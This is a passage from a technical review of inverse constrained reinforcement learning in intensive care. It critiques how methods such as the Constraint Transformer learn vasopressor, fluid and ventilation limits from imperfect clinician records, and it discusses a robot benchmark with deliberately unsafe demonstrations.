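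*Clinical Predictors of Adherence to Low Tidal Volume Ventilation Practice* reports adherence of only about 50%, with no difference on nights or weekends. This points towards habit rather than lapses, which one would expect to be more common when staff are tired or few, although a unit could also be short-staffed all week. *Organizational factors associated with adherence to low tidal volume ventilation* reports that about a third of ventilated patients without ARDS also get more than 8 mL/kg. The share is much the same among patients with ARDS in LUNG SAFE, so the diagnosis may make little difference to the settings.

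Sepsis treatment has its own routines. Most clinicians give two to three litres of fluid before starting a vasopressor, and the clinicians studied in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time, though many of their patients may not have needed one. Hazard D may also be partly routine, since clinicians often respond to low urine output with large volumes of fluid, even though this can do harm without helping the kidneys.

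Scattered mistakes are easier to remove because colleagues mostly act differently. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, try this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that clinicians seem to pursue instead of taking it as given. They learn a reward from all stays and use it to score each one. If the clinician's action at step $t$ has expected reward $r_{\text{sel}}(t)$ and the best available action has $r_{\text{opt}}(t)$, a stay of $n$ steps gets the score

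$$C=\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[r_{\text{sel}}(t)-r_{\text{opt}}(t)\big]\Big).$$

A stay scores 1 if every action was the best one according to the learned reward, and scores lower the more reward the clinician gave up. Bovenzi and colleagues discard the lowest-scoring stays (half of all stays in the main analysis) and relearn the reward from the rest.

This filter does not remove a habit that clinicians share, because the habit shapes the reward used for scoring. When clinicians leave low blood pressure untreated in 54% of cases, the procedure may even discard those who treated it. It is also unclear whether the discarded stays involved worse care. Bovenzi and colleagues found no association between discarding a stay and death in hospital among 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis in the successor database, MIMIC-IV. They point out that death is a crude measure,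 but the result gives no reason to assume that unusual treatment is bad treatment.

### When competent clinicians disagree

International guidelines recommend giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight within the first three hours of septic shock. Because the evidence is limited, the 2021 edition downgraded this to a weak recommendation, and practice varies, as *Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation* notes. Two large trials have compared the competing approaches.

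The CLASSIC trial randomised 1,554 patients with septic shock to restricted or standard fluids. The restricted group received a median of 1.8 litres during the trial, and the standard group received 3.8 litres. After 90 days, 42.3% of the restricted group and 42.1% of the standard group had died, with no difference in adverse outcomes, according to the review *Fluids in sepsis*.

CLOVERS, a trial in the United States, compared strategies that differed more broadly over 24 hours. Clinicians in the restrictive group relied mainly on vasopressors and gave fluid only as a rescue. Those in the liberal group started with a litre of fluid and gave more if signs of depletion persisted. *Fluid management for sepsis-induced hypotension in patients with advanced chronic kidney disease* describes both protocols. Mortality at 90 days and the rate of serious events were again similar between the groups.

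A doctor who gives twice as much fluid as a colleague is not necessarily making a mistake. The CLASSIC and CLOVERS trials support this only within limits, because their patients had already received fluid before randomisation (about three litres in CLASSIC and one to three in CLOVERS). Equal average outcomes can also hide patients who needed one approach and got the other. *Fluids and Early Vasopressors in the Management of Septic Shock* criticises CLOVERS on this point, because its investigators did not test beforehand which patients' circulation would respond to fluid.

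Constraint inference handles such disagreement badly. Suppose one hospital restricts fluids and another gives them freely, and 42% of patients die at each. If the written reward favours restoring blood pressure quickly by any means, a method trained on the first hospital's records may infer that large fluid volumes are dangerous, while one trained on the second's may infer that early vasopressors are. Pooling the records would make both treatments look partly acceptable, which is reasonable here, but it would do the same for a dangerous practice at one hospital.

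Clinicians can also use their judgement when setting ventilation. *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome* argues that some clinicians exceed the recommended volume because they decide the standard breath is too small for a particular patient, not because they are ignoring the protocol.

### Safe decisions that look unsafe in the records

A wrong height in the records can hide a breach or make a safe breath look like one. If a woman who is 160 cm tall gives her height as 165 cm, the usual formula puts her predicted weight at 57.0 kg instead of 52.4 kg. A breath of 440 mL then appears in the records as 7.7 mL/kg, within the limit, when it is really 8.4. If she understates her height, a safe breath can appear to exceed the limit. In the Aachen data, 48.4% of heights were self-reported, and doctors may have estimated some of the others by eye. Still, Huehn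 and colleagues found no clear association between the source of the height and the size of the breaths, so misreported heights may not explain much.

Other facts are missing from the records. Staff in LUNG SAFE measured plateau pressure, the pressure in the lungs at the end of a breath in, for only 40.1% of patients, so nobody can count breaches of a pressure limit in the rest. Zhao points out that the recorded action may be a drug being ordered rather than given.

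Researchers also distort irregular records when they convert them to equal time steps. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, 43 of which used equal time steps. A common method pairs the average measurements from one interval with the treatment given in the next, so that the measurements do not already reflect that treatment's effects.

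But clinicians often react within minutes. If a nurse sees high blood sugar at 14:10 and raises the insulin at 14:24, both events fall in the same hour. The processed data then pair the extra insulin with the normal blood sugar of the hour before, so the spike seems to follow the insulin. Frost and colleagues looked for high readings followed by insulin increases among 12,238 patients on insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. The median delay was 14 minutes, and more than 70% of the pairs came out in the wrong order, even with one-hour steps. This is close to the 77% probability ($1-14/60$) that two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same hour. For four-hour blocks, the probability is 94%.

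If a clinician promptly gave a vasopressor after a patient's blood pressure collapsed, the same processing would make it look as though the drug was given at normal pressure, before the collapse. A method that treats the records as safe behaviour would then learn to accept giving vasopressors at normal pressure, even though no clinician had decided to do that.

Frost and colleagues measured the consequences in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using 18 for training and six for the final test. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the simulator in place of animal studies. A trained program played a competent but imperfect clinician who adjusted the insulin at random intervals, from ten minutes to two hours. The team then trained three learning algorithms on the program's records, either unprocessed or resampled into steps of ten minutes, two hours or four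 hours.

With four-hour steps, all three algorithms did worse than the simulated clinician they had learned from, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithms trained on unprocessed records. Only training on unprocessed records consistently kept patients' blood sugar in a healthy range for longer and reduced the number of runs that ended early because it reached a life-threatening extreme. Retrospective evaluation did not reveal the problem, since on data resampled into the longer steps it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

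The effect may not be the same size in sepsis. The simulated clinician's timing was random, whereas real clinicians act sooner when a patient deteriorates, and the simulator tracks far fewer variables than an intensive-care unit does. The algorithms also optimised a known reward and did not infer constraints. Even so, the AI Clinician's use of four-hour blocks is another reason to doubt an estimate that puts its value at 99.5 and the clinicians' at 0.

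### Confounding by severity

Confounding by severity can make a life-saving treatment appear to increase deaths. Suppose half of a unit's 1,000 patients are much sicker than the rest, and the stronger treatment reduces deaths by a fifth in both groups. Clinicians give it to 10% of the less sick patients and 80% of the sicker ones.

| Patients | Deaths with weaker treatment | Deaths with stronger treatment |
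|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 45 of 450 (10%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Sicker | 50 of 100 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All | 95 of 550 (17%) | 164 of 450 (36%) |

Giving everyone the stronger treatment would lead to 240 deaths, compared with 300 if nobody received it. Without the split by severity, however, the treatment seems to double the death rate. Comparing patients of equal severity removes this error, provided the records capture severity.

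*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found this bias in learned treatment policies, which were too reluctant to recommend aggressive treatment. In the meta-analysis *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, restricting fluids did not reduce overall mortality in the randomised trials, but observational studies showed a larger benefit. The same bias could explain this difference if doctors gave more fluid to patients who were already more likely to die.

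The bias can also cause constraint inference to miss a real limit. A reward estimated from these records makes the stronger treatment look like a poor choice, so a clinician seeking that reward would avoid it even without a constraint. When clinicians avoid the treatment in patients who could not tolerate it, the low reward already explains their restraint, and the method infers no constraint.

### Unequal treatment in a learned norm

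In *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024) propose to learn how clinicians treat sepsis in one group of patients, apply the result to another group, and measure how far that group's actual treatment differs. They have trained models that predict clinicians' doses from the patient's condition, but so far they have compared the groups only by plotting the recorded doses. Women generally received less vasopressor than men, but the plots do not show whether women needed less.

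Bovenzi and colleagues report that, among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients stood to gain more than white patients from the treatment that most clinicians would choose. The difference was 0.0098 on a scale where the reward for a state runs from −1 to 1 ($p=0.026$). They found no such difference in sepsis. (Their introduction swaps the two conditions.) The effect is small, and the analysis compared groups by race, insurance, language and marital status in both conditions. The gain is also in units of the reward learned from the clinicians, so it measures distance from their consensus and is weak evidence about health. White patients made up 86% of the low-blood-pressure group, so the consensus mostly reflects how clinicians treat white patients.

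The ventilation data show how a constraint could inherit such a gap. In Aachen, the median breath size was 7.6 mL per kg of predicted weight for women and 6.8 for men. Huehn and colleagues found that recorded height explained the difference better than sex did, with each extra centimetre associated with 0.034 mL/kg less. The median man was 15 cm taller than the median woman, which accounts for about 0.5 of the 0.8 mL/kg gap. A method trained on data that include height would therefore learn that shorter people may have larger breaths for their predicted weight, although the guideline sets the same limit for everyone. Removing height and sex from the data would not fix this, because the method would then average the looser practice into the limit for all patients.

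### What counts as a violation

Every breach rate here depends on the limit chosen. In LUNG SAFE, about a third of ARDS patients received tidal volumes above 8 mL/kg, but *Lung-protective ventilation strategy in acute respiratory distress syndrome* puts adherence to the often recommended limit of 6 mL/kg at only 20 to 39%. Sepsis has no comparable standard limits. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that no single blood-pressure target suits every patient. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* shows that studies use cut-offs from one to three hours for "early" vasopressors, and that most let the clinician decide when a patient has had enough fluid.

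High-dose rescue treatment is probably the hardest case. Suppose a patient in septic shock has an arterial pressure that stays at 50 on 0.7 micrograms of vasopressor, and the doctor raises the dose to 1.0. Under a fixed cap of 0.75, this is a violation, like the 2.27% of physicians' decisions that Fang and colleagues counted. Under hazard B it is not, because that definition applies only when arterial pressure is above 95. Hazard B seems to give the better answer, since keeping to the cap might mean letting the patient die sooner. But the dose is unacceptable if it leaves this patient worse off than the alternatives would have, and we can't tell that from the records because they contain only what happened under the dose the doctor chose.

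Labelling the rescue dose safe creates a different problem, because the doctor may have raised it only after everything else had failed. If the recorded state leaves out those earlier attempts, the method learns that 1.0 is acceptable for anyone with a pressure of 50, including patients who would have recovered with more fluid.

Another patient with the same pressure may be receiving only comfort care, so the doctor rightly gives no vasopressor, but this still counts as hazard A. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but they expect that some remained and inflated the clinicians' rate of unsafe decisions. They also expect that some of the other flagged choices were deliberate, such as raising blood pressure to keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries after a brain haemorrhage. To tell these decisions from mistakes, an analyst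 would need to know what the doctor was trying to achieve and what the patient had agreed to, neither of which can be worked out from vital signs and doses.

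## The Constraint Transformer: constraints learned from sepsis and ventilation records

Two patients can have the same blood pressure and vasopressor dose even though one patient's doctor has already tried everything else and the other's has only just started treatment. Fang and colleagues built the Constraint Transformer to account for such differences by evaluating each decision using the patient's recorded history of condition and treatment. The method appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. The figures below come from the preprint, and the journal version may have corrected some of them.

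The sepsis records come from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that also supplied data for the AI Clinician. Each time step again covers four hours. The state describes the patient's condition, the action is a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, and a reward fixed in advance scores how the patient is doing. The researchers also applied the method to mechanical ventilation.

A longer history does not correct the timing errors that Frost and colleagues found in resampled records, because resampling discards the order of events within each four-hour block before the data reach the network.

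### Costs that depend on the patient's history

Earlier ICRL methods are mostly Markovian, meaning they evaluate an action only by the patient's current state. The Constraint Transformer instead uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its central operation, attention, computes how much each part of a sequence should influence the result at a given point. This attention is causal, so a decision on the second day can depend on the first day's records but not on the third's.

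A further layer then decides how much each step counts towards the cost of the whole sequence. In outline, if $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ given the history up to that point, and $w_t$ is the step's weight, the total is

$$C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,c_t .$$

The weights matter because a dangerous decision may last only four hours in a stay of several days. Suppose a stay has twelve steps, eleven with a cost of 0.05 and one with a cost of 0.90. With equal weights, the average is 0.12, the same as for a stay in which every step has a cost of 0.12. If the bad step gets a weight of 0.6 and the others share the remaining 0.4, the weighted average is 0.56.

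However, the training labels apply to whole sequences, so they don't identify which step made a sequence unacceptable. The network can reach the same total by attributing most of it to one step or spreading it across several. A large weight therefore shows that a step helped the network classify the sequence, but that step may not be the one that harmed the patient.

### Generating the violations

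To learn what is forbidden, the method needs examples of behaviour that the physicians avoided. The usual ICRL loop gets them by running the current policy, which is impossible with patients. Fang and colleagues generate them:

1. They train a world model on the records. Given a patient's history and a target reward, it predicts how treatment and the patient's condition continue.
2. They set the target unrealistically high, so that the model produces more aggressive treatment than the physicians gave.
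3. They label the generated sequences as violations and the physicians' records as acceptable, and train the cost network to separate the two.
4. They use the learned cost to train a treatment policy offline, which should earn reward while keeping its expected cost low.

The reasoning behind the second step is that the physicians wanted good results too. If they could have earned much more reward but did not, something presumably stopped them, and a model pushed towards that reward should encounter the same obstacle.

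The third step follows the gradient from the inference loop described earlier, with generated sequences in place of the policy's own. Physicians' records raise the feasibility of the actions they contain, and generated sequences lower it. We can get a feel for the result from an ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both. If an action makes up a share $p$ of the decisions in the records and $g$ of those in the generated sequences, such a classifier gives it a feasibility of

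$$\frac{p}{p+g}.$$

Physicians exceeded 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor in 2.27% of their decisions. If the generated sequences did so in 7.44%, the rate of the reward-only policy, the feasibility of these doses would be 0.23. The real network has a different training objective and uses each patient's history, so its values will differ. But they depend in the same way on how much more often the world model generates an action than the physicians chose it.

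This works less well for limits that clinicians often break. In LUNG SAFE, more than a third of patients with ARDS received breaths above 8 mL per kilogram. If a third of the decisions in the training records were above that limit, the feasibility of those decisions could not fall below 0.25, even if every generated breath were too large. For a dose that physicians give 2.27% of the time, the minimum is 0.02. Such a method can therefore learn to strongly prohibit a rare mistake, but can barely discourage a common one unless the history shows when it is dangerous.

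The labels also depend on the world model producing dangerous treatment when its target reward is high, but the model can reach that target in other ways. A patient's reward depends on luck and initial severity of illness as well as on treatment. In the records, high rewards probably belong mostly to patients who were never very ill and needed little vasopressor. A model that has learned this association can meet a high target by predicting an easy recovery without reckless dosing. The cost network would then learn to treat signs of an easy recovery as dangerous.

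When the target exceeds anything in the data, the model is also extrapolating. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* warns that generalising beyond clinical experience can lead to harmful recommendations. The Constraint Transformer uses the extrapolated sequences only as examples of bad treatment, so harmful ones are useful. Unrealistic ones are more of a problem. If generated blood pressures fluctuate less than real ones, for instance, the network can tell the two sets apart without learning anything about doses.

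Zhang and colleagues could check the imagined violations in Counterfactual KKT against the true limits of their simulated robots, but sepsis treatment has no known set of true limits to check against.

The fourth step also limits only the expected (average) cost, so a trained policy may still make individual recommendations with a high cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) adds a filter that checks recommendations while the system is running. The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, even though the policy's training had already taken constraints into account.

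### How physicians' errors enter the constraint

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the demonstrations are optimal in both satisfying the constraint and maximising reward. This combines the safety and optimality assumptions, and sepsis records give reason to doubt both. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications*, a 2023 paper they cite, states that suboptimal examples dominate retrospective treatment data.

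If a physician gives 0.9 micrograms to a patient who cannot tolerate it, the network trains on that decision as an acceptable example and learns to rate the dose as more feasible for patients with similar histories. The generated sequences have the opposite effect, so a rare error may do little harm. Repeating the same error in one kind of patient is more dangerous, because the network can identify such patients from their histories and learn that the dose is acceptable for them specifically. A model that ignored history would average the error with better decisions for other patients.

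Errors of omission enter the learned constraints more easily. In the audit by Festor and colleagues, clinicians left low arterial pressure untreated more often than not, and the training also counts such decisions as acceptable. If active treatment goes with better scores in the records, a world model built to produce high reward would probably treat such patients more actively, and the training would then label that treatment as the violation.

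The same thing can happen to any treatment that improves on common practice. Suppose some patients do better when a vasopressor starts early, but most physicians first give two or three litres of fluid. A world model with a high target might generate the early start because it leads to more reward. Since the sequence came from the model, it is labelled a "violation", and the policy learns to avoid the better treatment. This labelling relies on the argument that anything better than the expert must be unsafe. A high target also does not guarantee that the generated treatment would have been better.

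More records would not show which of these things has happened. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes constraint inference as inherently ill-posed, because several constraints can explain an expert's preferences equally well. The Constraint Transformer returns one of them, and which one depends partly on how high the researchers set the target reward.

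### How much the learned constraint adds

The headline results look good. The policy trained with the learned constraint never recommended more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor, compared with 2.27% of decisions for the physicians and 7.44% for the baseline. The baseline is a policy trained on reward alone with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for actions that vary continuously, such as doses. Fang and colleagues also give each policy a score that is higher when the policy agrees with physicians whose patients survived:

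| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| DDPG, reward only | 51.15 |
| Trained with a hand-written cost | 57.80 |
| Trained without a cost | 58.90 |
| Trained with the learned cost | 60.00 |

The full method scores 60.00 and the baseline 51.15, but they differ in both the learning algorithm and the constraint. The same type of policy trained without any constraint scores 58.90. The change of algorithm therefore accounts for 7.75 of the 8.85-point difference, and the learned constraint for 1.10. Those 1.10 points are less than one standard deviation of the scores, so they may well be noise.

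The hand-written cost shows even more clearly what the score can detect. It suppressed vasopressors almost entirely, which would be disastrous for many patients in septic shock, yet the resulting policy scored 57.80, only 1.10 points lower than with no constraint. A score that changes so little when a life-saving drug is nearly withdrawn is not much use for judging whether a subtler constraint is safe.

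Fang and colleagues are right that cost functions for medical decisions are difficult to write. Festor and colleagues make the same point about sepsis, where there is also no good simulator for finding the limits without endangering patients. But one hand-written cost that suppressed the drug is weak evidence against written limits in general, because it shows only that this cost was too strict or had the wrong weight.

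A comparison with another method that infers constraints from stored data would have been more demanding. Quan and colleagues had presented such a method, ICSDICE, at a conference in 2024, although Fang and colleagues state that none was available. Liu is a co-author of both papers. ICSDICE would have needed some adapting to patient histories, but the comparison would have shown whether the transformer and the world model improve on a simpler approach.

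### Agreement with physicians whose patients survived

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, describe evaluation as a severe challenge for learned sepsis policies. The survival-based score illustrates why, because severity confounds its seemingly sensible preference for policies that agree with physicians when their patients live and disagree when they die. The patients who live are mostly those who were less sick and needed less drug.

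Suppose 800 mildly ill patients receive 0.1 micrograms of vasopressor, and 40 of them die. Another 200 patients in deep shock receive 0.8 micrograms, and 100 of them die. Suppose also that a policy recommends 0.1 micrograms for everyone.

| Patients | Physicians' dose | Policy's dose | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| In deep shock | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 of 200 (50%) |

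Where the policy agrees with the physicians, 95% of patients survive, and where it disagrees, only half do. These rates make the policy look excellent even though the 200 patients in deep shock never received the 0.1 micrograms it recommends, and perhaps most of the 100 who survived would have died on that dose. A policy that recommends 0.8 micrograms for patients in deep shock and 0.1 for the rest agrees with the physicians in every case, including the 140 in which the patient died, so this kind of score can rate it lower than the first policy.

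This probably explains why the policy that gave almost no vasopressor did so well. Most patients who survive need little or none at most time steps, so a very low dose is close to what their physicians gave.

The evidence for the learned cost itself has the same weakness. Fang and colleagues report that the cost rises with mortality and conclude that the Constraint Transformer can capture unsafe states. But very sick patients die more often, so a network that only recognised very sick patients would produce the same pattern. Showing that the cost measures dangerous treatment would require comparing equally sick patients who received different doses and checking whether the cost is higher for the dose that did more harm.

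If the cost depended only on how sick the patient is, every dose available at a given moment would have the same immediate cost. The constraint could then influence the choice of dose only through predictions of how sick the patient will be later, which the reward already largely accounts for.

### A maximum dose of 0.11

The largest vasopressor dose that the constrained policy recommends is 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, near the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.2 range that the preprint gives as typical.

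This changes the meaning of the 0% result. A policy that never recommends a dose above 0.11 cannot exceed 0.75, or make an abrupt change of more than 0.75 between two time points, whatever it has learned about individual patients. The method was meant to replace a single cap with limits suited to each patient, so ideally it would recommend high doses for patients who need and can tolerate them and low doses for the others, but all the doses it recommended here would also fit under a flat cap of 0.11.

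For the 2.27% of decisions in which physicians gave a vasopressor dose above 0.75, the policy recommends at least 0.64 less, or under 15% of the physician's dose. Some of those patients were surely getting too much. Others were in deep shock, with an arterial pressure around 50, and a dose of 0.11 might have had almost no effect on them. Counting only high doses and sudden changes cannot reveal underdosing, because a policy that never gave vasopressors would score perfectly on both. It would have been useful to also count the hazards that Festor and colleagues defined, which include untreated low blood pressure.

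It is less clear why the maximum is so low. The learned cost may be too restrictive, as the cost functions of the imitation-based methods were in the robot experiments of Anwar and colleagues. The policy may also be imitating ordinary practice, in which most patients receive little or no vasopressor, and would then recommend low doses even without a constraint. Comparing the largest doses recommended with and without the learned cost would help distinguish these explanations.

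### The off-policy estimates

Fang and colleagues also use the physicians' records to estimate how well the policies would have performed. The policy with the learned constraint performs worst of those compared, according to the doubly robust estimate.

That looks damaging, but the estimate is a poor judge of this policy. When a physician gave 0.5 micrograms and the new policy never exceeds 0.11, the weight $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ in the correction term is zero. The formula then reduces to

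$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t),$$

the prediction of the fitted reward model, with no correction from what happened to the patient. For the patients who received high doses, who are the ones the constraint is about, the estimate is therefore only as good as that model. Weighted importance sampling is no way out. It multiplies the weights over a stay, so a single dose above 0.11 removes the whole patient from the estimate, and what remains is a sample of people who needed little vasopressor.

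The low estimate therefore does not show that the policy would harm patients. It does mean that the results are mixed, and that the favourable ones depend heavily on the survival-based score.

One reported figure also seems impossible. The preprint measures how far each policy's doses are from the physicians', and gives an error of 1.13 for the constrained policy's vasopressor doses. A policy that gives no vasopressor at all has an error of 0.32. Write $p$ for the physicians' doses, $a$ for the recommended ones, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ for the root mean square over all decisions. The error of giving nothing is $\lVert p\rVert$, so $\lVert p\rVert=0.32$. If no recommendation exceeds 0.11, then $\lVert a\rVert\le 0.11$, and the triangle inequality gives

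$$\lVert p-a\rVert\;\le\;\lVert p\rVert+\lVert a\rVert\;\le\;0.32+0.11=0.43 .$$

An error of 1.13 is more than twice the largest possible value. That maximum is the same if the error is a mean absolute difference, and about 0.46 if it is a mean squared difference.

If 1.13 is correct and is a root mean square, the same inequality also implies that the recommended doses have a root mean square of at least $1.13-0.32=0.81$. Some doses must then be above 0.75, which contradicts the headline figure of 0%. The most likely explanations are that there is a misprint, or that the errors and doses were measured on different scales or in different groups of patients. Until this is resolved, the error is not evidence of how closely the policy follows the physicians.

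## A robot benchmark with unsafe demonstrations added on purpose

Nobody knows the true limits of sepsis treatment, so nobody can measure how far the Constraint Transformer's learned costs are from them. In a simulation, researchers can set the limit, choose how often the demonstrators break it, and count how often the trained policy does. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this with five simulated robots in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They avoided human demonstrations because the limits that people obey are unknown. Even for a driving test built from recordings of German motorways, they trained artificial drivers to give the demonstrations.

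### Five robots and the limits on their position

Each robot has a limit on its position along one axis, $x$. The two-legged half-cheetah and walker and the four-legged ant must stay at or above $x=-3$. The swimmer, a chain of three segments, must stay at or below $x=0.5$. These four robots earn reward for covering distance and move more easily in the forbidden direction, so a robot trained without the limit tends to cross it. The fifth robot, a cart balancing a pole, earns more reward as it moves left, up to a maximum at $x=-0.01$. Its limit is at $x=-0.015$, so the best safe positions lie in a strip 0.005 wide.

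To get demonstrations, the researchers trained robots that knew the limit and discarded any run that broke it. The clean demonstrations are therefore safe by construction, though not necessarily optimal. Four methods then learned from them:

- BC2L trains a binary classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the current policy's, and uses the result as a constraint.
- GACL, the adversarial method, trains a similar classifier but has no separate constraint. If $\zeta(s,a)$ is the classifier's output, near 1 for acceptable behaviour and near 0 for forbidden behaviour, the policy maximises $r(s,a)+\log\zeta(s,a)$.
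- MECL is the maximum-likelihood approach of Scobee and Sastry, in the neural version that Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.
- VICRL also uses that likelihood, but learns a probability distribution over each feasibility instead of a single value.

The table gives the share of test runs in which the policy broke the true limit after learning from clean demonstrations. The number in brackets is the average reward collected without breaking the limit.

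| Robot | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% (3,478) | 47% (870) | 40% (3,025) | 0% (3,806) |
| Ant | 0% (7,214) | 0% (11,956) | 0% (8,546) | 2% (13,670) |
| Cart and pole | 100% (0.85) | 58% (5.73) | 73% (1.02) | 39% (6.64) |
| Walker | 0% (28) | 0% (49) | 19% (127) | 7% (93) |
| Swimmer | 42% (578) | 84% (142) | 88% (64) | 59% (191) |

Even with perfectly safe demonstrators, every method failed often on two of the five robots. A violation rate of 0% can also mean that the robot barely moved, as with GACL on the walker. Some violations may not come from the learned constraint, because the training algorithm does not guarantee that the policy obeys the constraint it is given. In a small grid world, where Liu and colleagues could inspect the constraints directly, most methods learned constraints that forbade more than the true one. Even so, every method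 except GACL produced a policy that matched the demonstrator's well.

### Adding the violations

For the main experiment, the researchers had the demonstrators take random actions during recording. This gave three levels of contamination, with 20%, 50% and 80% of trajectories containing a violation. The percentages count whole trajectories, so a 1,000-step half-cheetah run with one unsafe step counts the same as one that spends half its time in the forbidden zone.

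These levels are plausible in medicine. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians treating sepsis made hazardous choices in 2.2% of decisions overall. If those choices occurred at random, about 23% of stays with twelve decisions would contain at least one. Breaches of the breath-size limit in LUNG SAFE were even more common.

Liu and colleagues published the results at each level as training curves, without a table of final rates and rewards. The half-cheetah curves show this pattern:

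| Trajectories with a violation | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | Violations rise and safe reward falls, most of all for GACL and BC2L; MECL holds up best |
| 80% | MECL's performance also drops significantly |

On clean half-cheetah data, though, MECL already broke the limit in 40% of runs and GACL in none, so GACL's violation rate had more room to rise.

The random actions also made the demonstrators worse at their task, so the experiment violates the safety and optimality assumptions together. It does not cover clinicians whose unsafe actions improve the measured result.

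### Why GACL and BC2L were the most vulnerable

Liu and colleagues do not explain the ranking, but a small calculation suggests a reason. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a safe action and an unsafe one that earns 1 more unit of reward. The demonstrators take the unsafe action a fraction $p$ of the time, and the current policy takes it a fraction $g$ of the time. As with the Constraint Transformer, an ideal classifier rates the unsafe action at $p/(p+g)$.

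With safe demonstrators, $p=0$. The rating is 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, and GACL's policy never takes the action. If the demonstrators take it 5% of the time, the penalty becomes finite, and the policy can trade it against the extra reward. The two actions are equally attractive when

$$1+\log\frac{0.05}{0.05+g}=\log\frac{0.95}{0.95+(1-g)},$$

which gives $g\approx0.20$. The policy then takes the unsafe action four times as often as the demonstrators did.

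BC2L separates reward from constraint, but its classifier becomes less able to identify the unsafe action as the policy improves. Once the policy takes that action 5% of the time, as the demonstrators do, the ideal classifier rates both actions 0.5 and can't tell which is unsafe. If the demonstrators never took the unsafe action, its ideal rating would stay at 0 however rarely the policy took it.

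MECL also uses the reward as evidence. With $\beta=1$, it predicts that an unrestricted demonstrator would take the unsafe action 73% of the time, so it treats a share of 5% as strong restraint. Learning stops when the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations, which happens at a feasibility of 0.02. If the demonstrators take the action half the time, the feasibility rises to 0.37, and if they take it more than 73% of the time, the method finds no constraint. The real networks handle thousands of linked decisions, so the calculation explains the direction of the results better than their size.

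### What later work has measured

Liu and colleagues left robustness to such violations for future work. They suggested soft constraints that assume experts obey a limit only with a certain probability. Several later methods still assume that demonstrations are safe, and their tests do not show what happens when that assumption fails.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, treat everything in the demonstrations as feasible and look for forbidden behaviour only in trajectories that a policy generates. They present not mistakenly marking demonstrations as infeasible as an advantage of their method, but it is a weakness when the demonstrators are unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*,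 give lower values to actions in unfamiliar states, so that a robot that has strayed learns to return to familiar ones. They measure safety as the estimated probability that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones, so a dangerous state that demonstrators often visit counts as safe. Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, also assumes safe demonstrations.

Research outside constraint inference offers some encouraging evidence about random error. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) tested an imitation method on the video game BeamRider while replacing some actions with random ones. The average score was 11,453 without random actions and 10,735 when half the actions were random, a difference well within the spread of the results. But a game score does not measure whether the player broke a limit. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations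 Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) does address varying levels of constraint violation, using rankings of the demonstrations as extra information.

### Models that allow for imperfect demonstrators

The simplest way to allow for error is to lower the parameter $\beta$, which sets how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) lists the ability to work with suboptimal demonstrations as an advantage of the maximum-likelihood framework. That is true, but $\beta$ applies only to the reward. In the original yes-or-no model, a forbidden trajectory has probability zero whatever $\beta$ is. Lowering $\beta$ therefore allows for clinicians who choose poorly among safe treatments, but not for those who choose unsafe ones.

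VICRL represents a different kind of uncertainty by giving the feasibility of each state-action pair a Beta distribution (unrelated to the parameter $\beta$), which covers numbers between 0 and 1. Two pairs can have the same average feasibility of 0.9 but standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.03. The policy has to satisfy constraints sampled from the distribution, so it behaves more cautiously where the feasibility is uncertain. This probably helps when demonstrations are few. It helps less when they are plentiful and wrong, because consistent violations raise the estimated feasibility of the unsafe action and narrow its distribution. In the contaminated tests, VICRL was less robust than MECL, which has no such distribution.

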